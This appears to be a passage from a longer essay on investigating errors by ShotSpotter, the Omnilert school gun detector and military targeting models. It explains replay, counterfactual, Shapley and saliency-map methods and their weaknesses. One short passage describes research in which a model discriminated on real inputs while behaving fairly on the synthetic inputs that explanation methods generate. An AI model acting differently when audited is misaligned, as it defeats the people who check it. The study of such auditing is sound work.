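Each sensor records when a sudden loud sound arrives. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if sensor A picks up a bang half a second before sensor B, the source is about 170 metres closer to A. The places that fit this description form a curve on a map. A third sensor adds a second curve, and the bang came from where the two cross. More sensors help check the answer. If a building blocks the direct sound and one sensor picks up only an echo that arrives a tenth of a second late, the source will seem 34 metres farther from that sensor than it was. The alert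 may then give the wrong location even if the bang was a gunshot.

Software next classifies the sound as gunfire or as something else, such as fireworks. An employee of SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, listens to the recording and can confirm or change the label. If the label is gunfire, an alert goes to police dispatchers and officers' phones, typically with the location and the number of rounds.

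The reviewer's power to change the label became an issue in the prosecution of Michael Williams, a Chicago man charged with murdering a passenger in his car in 2020. Prosecutors relied partly on ShotSpotter. Williams's lawyers said the software had first labelled the sound a firework and a reviewer had changed the label to gunfire. The company denied altering evidence to help the police and said correcting the software was part of its reviewers' job. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence, and in July 2021, after Williams had spent almost a year in jail, they asked the judge to dismiss the case because they did not have enough evidence.

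So no court decided whether the reviewer was right. Reviewers are there to overrule the software when it is wrong, so a changed label is not suspicious in itself. But to assess the change, an investigator would need the audio, both labels, the time of the change and the reviewer's reason. It would also help to know how often sounds that reviewers relabeled from "firework" to "gunfire" turned out to be shots.

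### What 9% measures

The Chicago Office of Inspector General, in *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), examined 50,176 alerts that had sent police to a location in the 17 months to the end of May 2021, or nearly 100 a day. Police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those outcomes indicated evidence of a gun crime. That is 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. EFF (2021), a digital rights group, incorrectly gives the second figure as 9%.

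Neither percentage measures how often ShotSpotter mistakes other sounds for gunfire, because someone can fire a gun and leave before police arrive, and the officers may not find the casings. The deputy inspector general, Deborah Witzburg, said that the report was not about technological accuracy. SoundThinking replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is digital evidence of gunfire. That argument assumes that the alerts are reliable. If both the software and the reviewer mistook a firework for gunfire, the company would have to count it as a shooting.

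Testers could measure the gunshot sensors' accuracy by firing guns and setting off fireworks at known times and places. The company has claimed 97% accuracy, but the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, wrote in 2021 that the company had not released a scientifically valid study to support the figure.

Police records also could not show whether the technology worked. More than 8,000 alerts had no recorded outcome. PBS quotes the inspector general's complaint that the department's record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis."

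The office also found, in *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021), that ShotSpotter had changed how police behaved. Some officers saw people differently in neighbourhoods with frequent alerts. A false alert could therefore do lasting harm by adding to an area's reputation, which might count against the next person officers stopped there.

### Adam Toledo, 2021

At 2:36 a.m. on 29 March 2021, Chicago officers Eric Stillman and Corina Gallegos heard a ShotSpotter alert over the radio. Gallegos also had the ShotSpotter app on her phone. About a minute later, Stillman saw 13-year-old Adam Toledo and a 21-year-old man in an alley. He turned off the headlights of their unmarked car and drove in.

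Toledo ran. Stillman chased him and saw a pistol in his right hand. Toledo stopped at a gap in a fence and tossed the gun behind it. As he turned round with his hands rising, Stillman shot him once in the chest, killing him.

The city's police oversight agency, the Civilian Office of Police Accountability, reported in its *Summary Report of Investigation* (2021) that police found seven casings nearby that they associated with the pistol. ShotSpotter was therefore right about the gunfire, but may have been wrong about the number of shots. Three sensors each counted nine, the alert Stillman heard gave eight, and a neighbour heard seven.

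About two minutes later the sensors recorded another burst, presumably Stillman's own shot. Two sensors counted one shot and the third counted two, though Stillman fired only once. Echoes might explain the extra shots, but the agency listed the counts without trying to reconcile them. The difference between seven and eight rounds probably had little effect on what Stillman did. He said that several rounds suggested a real shooting, whereas one might mean that somebody had carelessly fired into the air.

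The agency examined the alert mainly to decide whether the officers were entitled to stop the pair. American police may briefly detain a person on reasonable suspicion of a crime. Courts have compared a ShotSpotter alert to an anonymous tip, which does not establish reasonable suspicion without specific facts to support it. The agency gave little weight to some of the officers' other reasons. For example, the officers could not explain why they considered this a "high gang area", and turning away from an unmarked car with its lights off was not very suspicious.

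But the pair were less than a block from the reported gunfire very soon after it. It was the middle of the night, and the officers had seen nobody else. The agency marked the complaint about the stop "not sustained", which means there was not enough evidence to prove it.

It did find that the shooting violated department policy, and recommended that the department dismiss Stillman. Toledo was obeying Stillman's orders when Stillman fired. Stillman had run past possible cover and had not waited for other officers, who arrived within two minutes of the shot. This finding would stand even if the alert had been perfect. The alert matters because it brought the officers to the alley expecting to find someone with a gun.

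The alert was also better documented than the officers' actions. The agency had the sensors' counts, and *COPA Releases Video and Other Materials of Fatal Officer Involved Shooting* (2021) lists six ShotSpotter recordings among the files the agency made public. Both officers had turned on their body cameras late, so investigators had no sound from the start of the encounter and could not check what the officers first shouted.

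### The boy with fireworks, 2024

On the night of 25 January 2024, three Chicago officers answering another ShotSpotter alert saw a boy standing near a house. One officer got out of the car, heard a loud bang and fired towards the boy. The shot missed. The bang came from fireworks, according to the oversight agency's statement in ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024). HuffPost reported that police recovered no weapon and that the department put the officer on administrative duty for 30 days.

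The officer fired in reaction to a bang, so the alert was not the immediate reason for firing. But an officer who has just learned of gunfire is more likely to mistake a firework for a gunshot. The alert may therefore have affected how the officer interpreted the bang, just as the Vincennes crew's expectation of an attack may have shaped what they thought they saw.

Fireworks may have set off the alert too. Investigators could check by comparing the sensor recordings with the sound on the officers' body cameras and asking whether the software had originally labelled the first sound a firework. If it had, the reviewer's decision would be part of the reason an armed officer was standing in front of the boy.

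Mayor Brandon Johnson called ShotSpotter "unreliable and overly susceptible to human error" during his campaign. He later announced that the city would pay $8.6 million for a final nine months. The inspector general's office was concerned about accuracy, but it had also warned that the technology sent officers into possible danger with little information, according to WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts ‘Rarely’ Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime*.

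### Kenwood High School, 2025

Omnilert, the gun-detection system used by Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland, searches images from ordinary security cameras for people and the objects around them. It gives a possible gun a confidence score, and if the score passes a threshold, someone at the company looks at the image before sending an alert. The school district's safety staff then either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it.

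On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. All the times below except the dispatch time come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

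| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent out the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police officer reviewed it and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Dispatchers sent officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived |

Officers, several with guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no gun, and nobody fired. As police were leaving, one officer told the boys, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem," according to the lawsuit quoted in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*.

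The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal had opened it on a phone and enlarged the picture, which could have made the text message about the cancellation easy to miss. The principal reported noticing the message only after police had cleared the school grounds.

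In November 2026 the four boys sued the district, the police and Omnilert. The suit claims that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. A log of when the principal's phone displayed the cancellation could help to establish whether the principal saw it before calling. The district needs a better way to show cancellations if the principal never saw it, and a clear rule on who may overrule its safety staff if the principal saw it and called anyway.

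The doubt about the object also disappeared as people passed the report on. The principal wrote that it "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. But the first officer to arrive was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The district says that principals receive alerts only for awareness. But a principal who sees a picture of a possible gunman outside the school seems unlikely to do nothing. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get the alerts, having everyone use the same app, and holding training twice a year. The district said it had trained its administrators before switching Omnilert on, but it had no attendance logs to prove this.

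CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reported that Omnilert at first said the system had "operated as designed". After the boys sued, the company apologised for what they had gone through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also defended its practice of sending people any image that could show a firearm, saying that missing a real gun would be the worst outcome.

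### Competing explanations of one image

Nobody disputes that Omnilert was wrong, but explanations of the error differ. The company blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Allen described the pose as "two hands and one finger out" in an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student*. An officer at the scene guessed that the way the boys were eating caused the error, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school*.

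The inspector general concluded that the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand had triggered the alert, not the bag. This seems to contradict the district's statement that all alerts are based on objects.

One or more of these explanations could be right, but none of the published accounts describes an experiment that would show which are faithful. An engineer with the original frame and software could test them as in the hypothetical truck case, by blanking out the bag or the hand, or by evening out the lighting. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a detector, might suggest what to try first.

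The cause of the alert matters because the district runs the software on thousands of cameras, though knowing it would not change anyone's view of the handcuffing. If a hand held near the hip is enough to trigger an alert, any pupil taking out a phone is at risk. If glare caused the alert, better lighting might help.

The inspector general also found that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because it looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because a detector that is not given a person's race can still make more mistakes with dark skin in poor light, for instance if its training images included few such examples. One image is not enough to show whether Omnilert does this, so an investigator would need to compare false alerts across many pupils, cameras and lighting conditions. Allen's grandfather, who still believes that race played a part, also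 asked whether the principal would have reported the image if the boys had been white, which testing the software could not answer.

### A rare error on thousands of cameras

According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert had a confidence rating of 90%, but that does not mean there was a 90% chance of a gun. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the district had received since 2023 had required a call to the police.

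Both figures can be true because guns at schools are rare and the district has so many cameras. The boys' lawyer says Baltimore County gets 12 false alerts a day. Across the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted, that would be about one false alert per camera every two years. Almost every alert would be false even though each camera would rarely make a mistake. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had a similar problem because there were many friendly aircraft in the sky and very few missiles.

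The lawsuit calls the other 99% of alerts false positives. Most probably were, but some alerts that "did not require police" could have correctly flagged a real gun, such as one on a school police officer's belt.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts but increase the risk of missing a gun. Omnilert failed to detect the pistol that a student used to kill another at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The company said the gun was never visible to a camera. If so, a lower threshold would not have helped. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor has sued, arguing that Omnilert knew or should have known about the system's limits. It also reports that a rival system, ZeroEyes, put a school into lockdown after mistaking a clarinet for a weapon.

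### The officer's point of view

American courts judge police force by whether it was objectively reasonable, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Graham v. Connor* in 1989. As the Toledo investigators explained, this means looking at the situation as a reasonable officer on the scene would have seen it, without hindsight, and allowing for split-second decisions. Police may use deadly force if they reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, that someone poses an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

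If an officer had shot one of the boys at Kenwood after he reached into his pocket, a court would have considered the report of a person with a weapon, the boy's movement, the light and the distance. Three people had cancelled the alert 17 minutes earlier, but that would have mattered only if the officer knew about it or should have known. What made the detector react to Allen's hand would hardly have mattered, so the court could have examined the officer's decision carefully without looking into the mistake that brought the officer there.

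The test has a sensible purpose, because an officer on the way to a reported gunman cannot audit a camera system. Police told The Baltimore Banner that their response at Kenwood was proportionate to the information they had. That may be true of the officers who drew their guns, but it does not excuse the people who informed them. The lawsuit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture and did not look at it first. If that is true, a court could ask whether a reasonable officer would have taken a few seconds to look.

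An alert's reliability can also matter in court, because judges deciding whether a stop was lawful consider how reliable the reports to police were. The Toledo investigators found that courts in ShotSpotter cases had mostly assumed without discussion that the system was reliable. Published error rates would make that assumption harder to defend. A police department that knew how few Omnilert alerts needed a police response could also tell its officers to look at the image before drawing their guns.

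Chicago's policy is stricter than the constitutional test. It makes deadly force a last resort and requires officers to try to calm a situation where they can, so the oversight agency could criticise what Stillman did before he fired. But like the constitutional test, the policy applies to the officer, and it does not require anyone to find out why a sensor or camera raised an alarm.

The Kenwood lawsuit could require that, because it includes claims against Omnilert. The boys' lawyer told WSVN that the case involves product liability as well as negligence and civil rights. If the case goes ahead, their lawyers could ask the company for the original frame, the software version, the threshold and the results of earlier tests. If the parties settle first, the public may never see any of these.

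## Explaining a detector or a scoring model after the event

An expert with the original camera frame and software could test what set off the Kenwood alert. But no published inquiry into that alert, or into the strikes in Gaza, al-Qaim and Minab, includes such a test on a learned model, so most of the evidence about explanation methods comes from laboratories.

### Replay comes first

If replaying the stored input reproduces the original score, as it did for the hypothetical truck, investigators can start changing the input, and the results will apply to the model that raised the alert. If the replay returns 0.64 instead of 0.91, something in the record is wrong, and any explanation they compute will be about a different decision.

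The mismatch may have a simple cause, such as someone having saved a compressed copy of the image. The replayed model may also differ slightly from the one that was deployed. *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for military vehicles and aircraft, and warns that shrinking it to fit on a drone may change which features a detection is attributed to. An investigator who replays the full-size version on a workstation could therefore be explaining the wrong model.

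Once the replay matches, investigators can look for a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the output to change. For the hypothetical truck, one such explanation is that it would have scored only 0.22 without the trees. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) points out that anyone with the model can check a claim like this by running it on the altered input. If the output changes as claimed, it doesn't matter whether the software that searched for the alteration used shortcuts.

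Feature attribution and saliency maps instead give each input, or each part of an image, a share of the credit for the output. All of these methods need stored material.

| Method | What it can show | What someone must have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Whether the record reproduces the original output | The input, exact software version, settings and original output |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change that would have altered the output | The same, in a form that lets investigators run altered inputs |
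| Feature attribution | Each input's share of the score, compared with a reference case | The same, plus data on the people or objects used as the reference |
| Saliency map | Which parts of an image influenced the model | The raw frame and the model; some methods also need its internal weights |
| Error rate on similar cases | How often the model gets such cases wrong | The model, and many comparable inputs whose right answers are known from other evidence |

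### A displaced man who scores 0.73

Suppose an army scores people with a model that has only three yes-or-no inputs. They resemble the features reported for Lavender, but the weights are invented:

log-odds = −4 + 2.0 (shares a chat group with a known operative) + 1.5 (changed phone) + 1.5 (changed address)

The model turns the log-odds into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), so log-odds of 0 give a score of 0.5. The army flags anyone who scores 0.7 or more.

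A civilian has fled his home and lost his phone. He belongs to a neighbourhood chat group that an operative has also joined. His log-odds are −4 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73, and the army flags him. Investigators replay the score and then change one input at a time.

| Change | Log-odds | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.73 | Yes |
| No shared chat group | −1.0 | 0.27 | No |
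| Same phone as before | −0.5 | 0.38 | No |
| Same address as before | −0.5 | 0.38 | No |

The army would not have flagged him without the chat group, but it also would not have flagged him if he had kept his phone, or if he had stayed at home. A report that gives only one of these reasons is accurate, but it influences what readers focus on. They will think about whom he knew if it mentions the chat group, and about the bombing that drove him out if it mentions his address. An army that decides which counterfactual to publish can therefore choose the least embarrassing one.

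Feature attribution is meant to avoid picking one factor. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula, in which the model's inputs take the place of the players:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

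Here φᵢ is the share of input i, N is the full set of d inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The square bracket is the amount that input i adds when it joins the group, and the fraction weights the groups so that the sum is an average over every order in which the inputs could join. The three inputs in the invented model can join in six orders, and the phone adds 1.5 to the log-odds in all six, so its share is 1.5. An exact calculation needs the output for every possible group, and 20 inputs form over a million groups. With more inputs than that, analysts usually estimate the shares by sampling.

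To use the formula, an investigator has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. The investigator could compare the man with someone who has none of the three factors, or with the wartime population, in which, say, 90% of people have changed phones, 90% have moved and 5% share a chat group with an operative. The average person in that population has 1.35 of the 1.5 points for changing phones, so the man's own change of phone adds only 0.15.

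| Input | Share measured from zero | Share measured against the wartime population |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chat group | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Changed phone | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Changed address | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.2 |

Both columns are correct, but they could lead a reviewer to very different findings. Measured from zero, the phone and the address account for 60% of the total. Measured against the wartime population, they account for 14%, and a reviewer could conclude that displacement hardly mattered. Yet if the man had kept both his phone and his home, he would have scored 0.12. Displacement has a small share in the second column only because the war had displaced nearly everyone. A learning review ought to find that the model was wrong to raise scores for so common a circumstance.

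Counting flags is a more direct way to find it. Among civilians who share a chat group with an operative, the model flags those who have both moved and changed phones. If 5% of them move and 5% change phones in peacetime, and the two are unrelated, the model flags one in 400. If both shares rise to 90%, it flags about four in five.

An inquiry therefore has to choose a comparison before it can name a cause. Only membership of the chat group distinguishes the man from an equally displaced neighbour, while his phone and address distinguish him from a group member who stayed at home. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist on which analysts would report the reference they used for comparison, the exact output they explained, what they counted as a feature and how they sampled.

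Inputs that change together cause more trouble. Suppose a model used only phone changes, but the people who changed phones were exactly the people who moved. One kind of Shapley calculation replaces the absent inputs with values from the reference cases and gives the change of address no credit. Another kind estimates the absent inputs from the known ones and splits the credit equally between the phone and the address. The first answer is better for an inquiry into what the model used, but it relies on running the model on invented cases, such as a person who moved but kept their old phone.

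Investigators cannot tell from these numbers whether the man belonged to an armed group. Membership was never an input to the model, so attribution methods cannot assign it a share of the score and counterfactuals cannot vary it. "The system flagged him because he was an operative" could not be a faithful explanation of this model even if he had been one. Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions describe how a model behaves and do not establish causes in the world. To find out whether he was a civilian, investigators would need evidence from outside the model.

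### Heat maps that survive a scrambled model

A photograph has far more than three inputs, so analysts use saliency maps, also called heat maps. Some methods calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score, which requires the model's internal weights. Others hide random parts of the image thousands of times and average the results, and need only the model's outputs.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, shows how a heat map might help a submarine crew. In its example, a classifier's scores leave it unclear whether a vessel is military, with 28% for "training ship", which the white paper counts as civilian, and 20% for "patrol boat". The heat map for "patrol boat" highlights an object at the bow. The officer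 zooms in, sees a harpoon and realises that the vessel is a whaler. Like the pipes in the truck example, the harpoon is a plausible explanation for one specially chosen image. Investigators would still want to erase it from the image and see whether the "patrol boat" score fell.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. The team replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. This destroyed what the models had learned, so any map that explained them should have changed. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same. With some other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomized several blocks of the network.

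The team also trained models on shuffled labels, which the models could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of properly trained models. Again, some maps highlighted plausible parts of the image. Even an edge detector, which uses no information about the model, produced pictures much like certain saliency maps. A map that neatly outlines a vehicle may therefore look convincing because of the vehicle's edges.

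Later work was more favourable to particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) redesigned the tasks so that each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. The paper did not dispute that a useful map has to depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the randomisation tests to detectors, which matter more for targeting than whole-image classifiers do. But the review *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) found that research on evaluating explanations of detectors was still "limited and fragmented".

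Different methods also disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties. They attribute much of the disagreement to the methods measuring different things, as the two columns for the displaced man do. That explanation is reasonable, but an army or a victim's lawyer could still run several methods and present only the result that best supports their case. An inquiry can prevent this by choosing the method and the reference before anyone sees a result.

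### Tests on aerial and military images

Blacking out part of an image, which seems the simplest check, can mislead. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, used a classifier that gave an aerial photograph a score of 90% for farmland. When they covered part of the farmland with a black rectangle, the score rose to 99%. When most of the picture was black, the score was still 38%.

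The classifier probably still had plenty of field to go on and had never been trained on black rectangles, so its response to them meant little. The first result is therefore weak evidence that the farmland had counted against "farmland". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes it a condition of faithful attribution that the changes used to test a model be of a kind it was trained to handle. For the Kenwood frame, investigators could replace Allen's hand first with a black patch and then with background from the same camera, and see whether the results agreed.

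Klotz and colleagues then tested five explanation methods on three collections of satellite and aerial images. On one collection, the methods scored between 0.65 and 0.68 on one measure of faithfulness, while maps of random numbers scored 0.57. The team also tested whether the measures stayed steady under small disturbances and reacted to large ones. The two faithfulness measures scored 0.56 and 0.60 out of 1, and the best measure of any kind, a measure of stability, scored 0.79. The checks a reviewer might use to certify an explanation are therefore weak on the sort of image a targeting detector processes.

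The invented truck classifier that relied on trees has real counterparts. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, studied a benchmark of radar images of ten military vehicles, which researchers have used for more than 25 years. A network identified 99.1% of the vehicles correctly. It still got 73.3% right when the centre of every image was blanked out to remove the vehicle, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

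Shaya trained separate networks on the blanked images, so this result shows that the background reveals the answer, but not how much an ordinary network relies on it. In an older experiment that Shaya cites, removing the background from images given to an already trained classifier reduced its accuracy from 98% to 33%. This is closer to what an investigator would do. Part of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar blank areas, as with the farmland, but together the two experiments make a strong case that classifiers can rely on the background.

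A network trained on two simple scenes from a newer collection, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, identified 96.8% of vehicles in those scenes but only 22.8% in three cluttered ones. When Shaya trained and tested it on the vehicles alone, accuracy in the cluttered scenes rose to 30.8%. Shaya also tried a model that others had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It got 79.2% from the background alone, so it relied more on the background than the first network did. Nobody could have told this from the headline accuracy, because both models scored 99.1% on the military vehicles.

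Attribution can detect this kind of fault. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) divided military radar images into vehicle, shadow and background and calculated a Shapley value for each part. The background's share was above 20% in every ordinary model, and in two of them it was larger than the vehicle's. After a change in training, the background's share fell below 10%. These figures are easier to interpret than a map of thousands of pixels because three parts make only eight combinations and each part means something to an investigator.

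Published military systems don't always come with such measurements. The detector that Al-Omari and colleagues built finds 88.3% of the objects in its test images, and 90.7% of its detections are correct. It can also produce Shapley heat maps, which the team says would let an operator see whether a detection depended on a vehicle's chassis or on a shadow. The team gives one example but no measure of how good the explanations are, and leaves tests with operators for later. Richard, Habonneau and colleagues, in *AI explainibility and acceptance*, tested operators who were classifying sonar images to find sea mines. Heat maps slowed the operators down and did not improve their classifications, though half of them saw some use in the maps.

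### Two tests, opposite verdicts

Suppose a detector starts every vehicle at a score of 0.1. It adds 0.5 if there are trees on the left, the right or both sides, and 0.3 if there is a long tube on the roof. A vehicle with trees on both sides and a tube on the roof scores 0.9.

One explanation for the score is the trees on the left, and another is the tube. If investigators keep only the left-hand trees, the score is 0.6, and if they keep only the tube, it is 0.4, so the trees look like the better explanation. If they instead delete each feature in turn, deleting the left-hand trees doesn't change the score, because the other trees are still there, but deleting the tube lowers it to 0.6, so the tube looks better.

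Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these two standard tests, and a third that checks how well an explanation predicts changes in the score, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of test has to be justified by what the explanation is for, and work through the example of the notices American lenders send to people they turn down. The same reasoning applies to a strike. Reviewers would use the deletion test to find out whether this vehicle would have escaped without the tube. In a learning review, they would also want to know whether trees alone could endanger other vehicles, and for that they would need the test that keeps only the trees.

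Faithfulness scores can also be distorted. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, studied 600 pedestrian detections from two collections of street video. The test deleted the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest and recorded how fast the detection score fell. A smaller area under the resulting curve counted as more faithful. But a weak detection starts with a lower score, so the area under its curve is smaller from the start. The area correlated with detection strength at 0.70 to 0.82, so explanations of weak detections looked more faithful even if they were no better. When Florez-Zela compared only detections of similar strength, faithfulness still differed between the two collections, so a method that has passed its tests on one city's cameras may do worse on another's. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case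 study of breast scans, lists other choices that affect such tests, including the size of the altered patches and what replaces them.

A more convincing test is to plant a flaw in the model. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added an artificial shortcut to a growing share of the training images, so that the classifiers came to depend on it and could no longer recognise the real content. A sound method should then give the real content less credit. On pictures of faces, one method that explains images through named concepts gave it more, with a correlation of −0.84, though its result on a second collection was not statistically significant. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared Shapley-based scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effect of changing each feature directly. The correlation for importance was only 0.26 to 0.28,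 and the scores did not reliably predict whether a change would raise or lower the output. This is only indirect evidence about a scoring model, because internal features are not the same as inputs such as a phone or an address.

An investigator can use a heat map or a Shapley value to decide which experiment to run next, but should base the finding on the experiment's results.

### What a frozen model allows

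Investigators who have a frozen copy of a model and its stored inputs can run the same moment thousands of times, changing one thing or several at once. Fogarty could not put the sailor who called out the wrong altitude through the same half-minute again, and even if he could, the man would have known how it ended. A model's output isn't affected by fatigue, loyalty to colleagues or memory of earlier runs. Investigators can find that, in wartime, the model flags about four in five of the civilians who share a chat group with an operative, without understanding its weights. Such tests are the best answer to the claim that a neural network can never be held to account because nobody can read it.

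Reviewers can also measure how often the detector errs on similar cases. If they collect 200 images of civilian trucks in terrain like the strike site, and the detector marks 30 as launchers, its false alarm rate in such terrain is about 15%, give or take five percentage points. This rate also helps reviewers judge the people who approved the detector, since they could have run the same test before anyone used it.

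A network's accuracy can fall sharply when it sees a vehicle from an angle missing from its training images. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken from some viewing angles and tested them at others. Accuracy was 83% to 89% at a single training angle, but it averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Accuracy was even lower for vehicle types that had no training images at the test angle when most other types did. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised only 9% of these vehicles and mostly mistook them for types it had seen from the test angle. An inquiry into a misidentified lorry would need to know the angle it was seen from and which vehicles the training images showed from that angle.

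These experiments also need correct answers from a source other than the model. People can often label trucks in photographs reliably, but it is much harder to find several hundred people from a war zone who are known for certain to belong, or not to belong, to an armed group. Without such cases, investigators can measure how the model's scores change but not how often it is wrong.

### Four ways to lose the experiment

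Suppose engineers retrain the model after the army flags the displaced man, and the weight for changing phones drops from 1.5 to 0.5. A reviewer who runs the new version on the old inputs gets a score of 0.50, below the threshold, and may suspect that an officer added the man's name by hand. A review therefore needs an archived copy of the version that was running at the time.

The loss of inputs is harder to notice. A database may show the man's current phone and address but not what it held on the day he was scored. If someone has since corrected a mistaken chat-group record, the replay gives 0.27 and the error that led to his death is no longer visible. The same problem arises with an image detector when only a recording of the operator's screen survives, with boxes already drawn over the raw picture.

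Many systems are chains of models, and each model needs its own record. "Changed phone" might come from software that matches handsets to people, and "shares a chat group" from another program that links accounts to names. If each of the three inputs has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about one person in seven has at least one wrong input. An explanation of the final score could then correctly show that the score relied on a change of phone, even though that change never happened. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB acknowledge that explaining the layers of such a system in combination is "highly challenging". Their design logs everything the system shows and every click by the user. This would help a reviewer trace which model failed, provided the log also included the data passed between models.

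The last obstacle is that a company may refuse to hand over its model, claiming it is a trade secret. But replay and many attribution methods only require submitting inputs and seeing outputs, which investigators could do on the company's own machines under agreed supervision. They should not rely on explanations the company has prepared. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a model discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that two popular explanation methods generate, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. Realistic test cases chosen by the investigators make this kind of deception harder.

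*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tests a compromise on credit data. The owner keeps a readable model secret but discloses, for each decision, a rule that the model always follows. Everyone who matched a disclosed rule got the stated outcome. Explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case, wrongly covered 3% to 20% of the cases that the model had given the opposite outcome. For the displaced man, the army could disclose that its model flags anyone who has all three factors. An inquiry could verify this rule and judge whether it was reasonable, but would not learn the model's other rules.

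### Models that people can read from the start

The three-factor model needs no explanation software, because anyone can read its weights. Being able to read them helps most before the army uses the model. An officer who saw the formula in peacetime could work out that a bombing campaign would make two of the factors true of almost everyone, and could ask for a different model. To find the same problem in an opaque network, someone would have to think of testing it on displaced people.

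Researchers have built readable models for images too. The classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) produces a map of how much each patch of an image contributes to the result, so nobody has to estimate the contributions afterwards. The maps changed when the researchers scrambled the classifier's weights, as they should. For the truck, a map like this could show that the patches with trees contributed most of the score. Investigators would still need the training images to learn why the model relied on those patches.

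A readable model can also be wrong, like the Israeli army's reported formula for counting the people in a house. If an army objects that giving up an opaque model would reduce accuracy, it can measure any loss by running both models on the same cases. Those cases should include the conditions it expects in the war, since the accuracy of Shaya's network fell from 96.8% to 22.8% when only the scenery changed.

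## Language models that write their own reasons

The Kenwood camera alert left investigators with an image and a score. A language model can also give reasons for its output in plain English. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported that the Maven Smart System uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets, "drafting automated legal justifications for each strike along the way". If so, there may have been a written justification for striking the Minab site, which any reviewer would want to read.

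### One sentence in a news article

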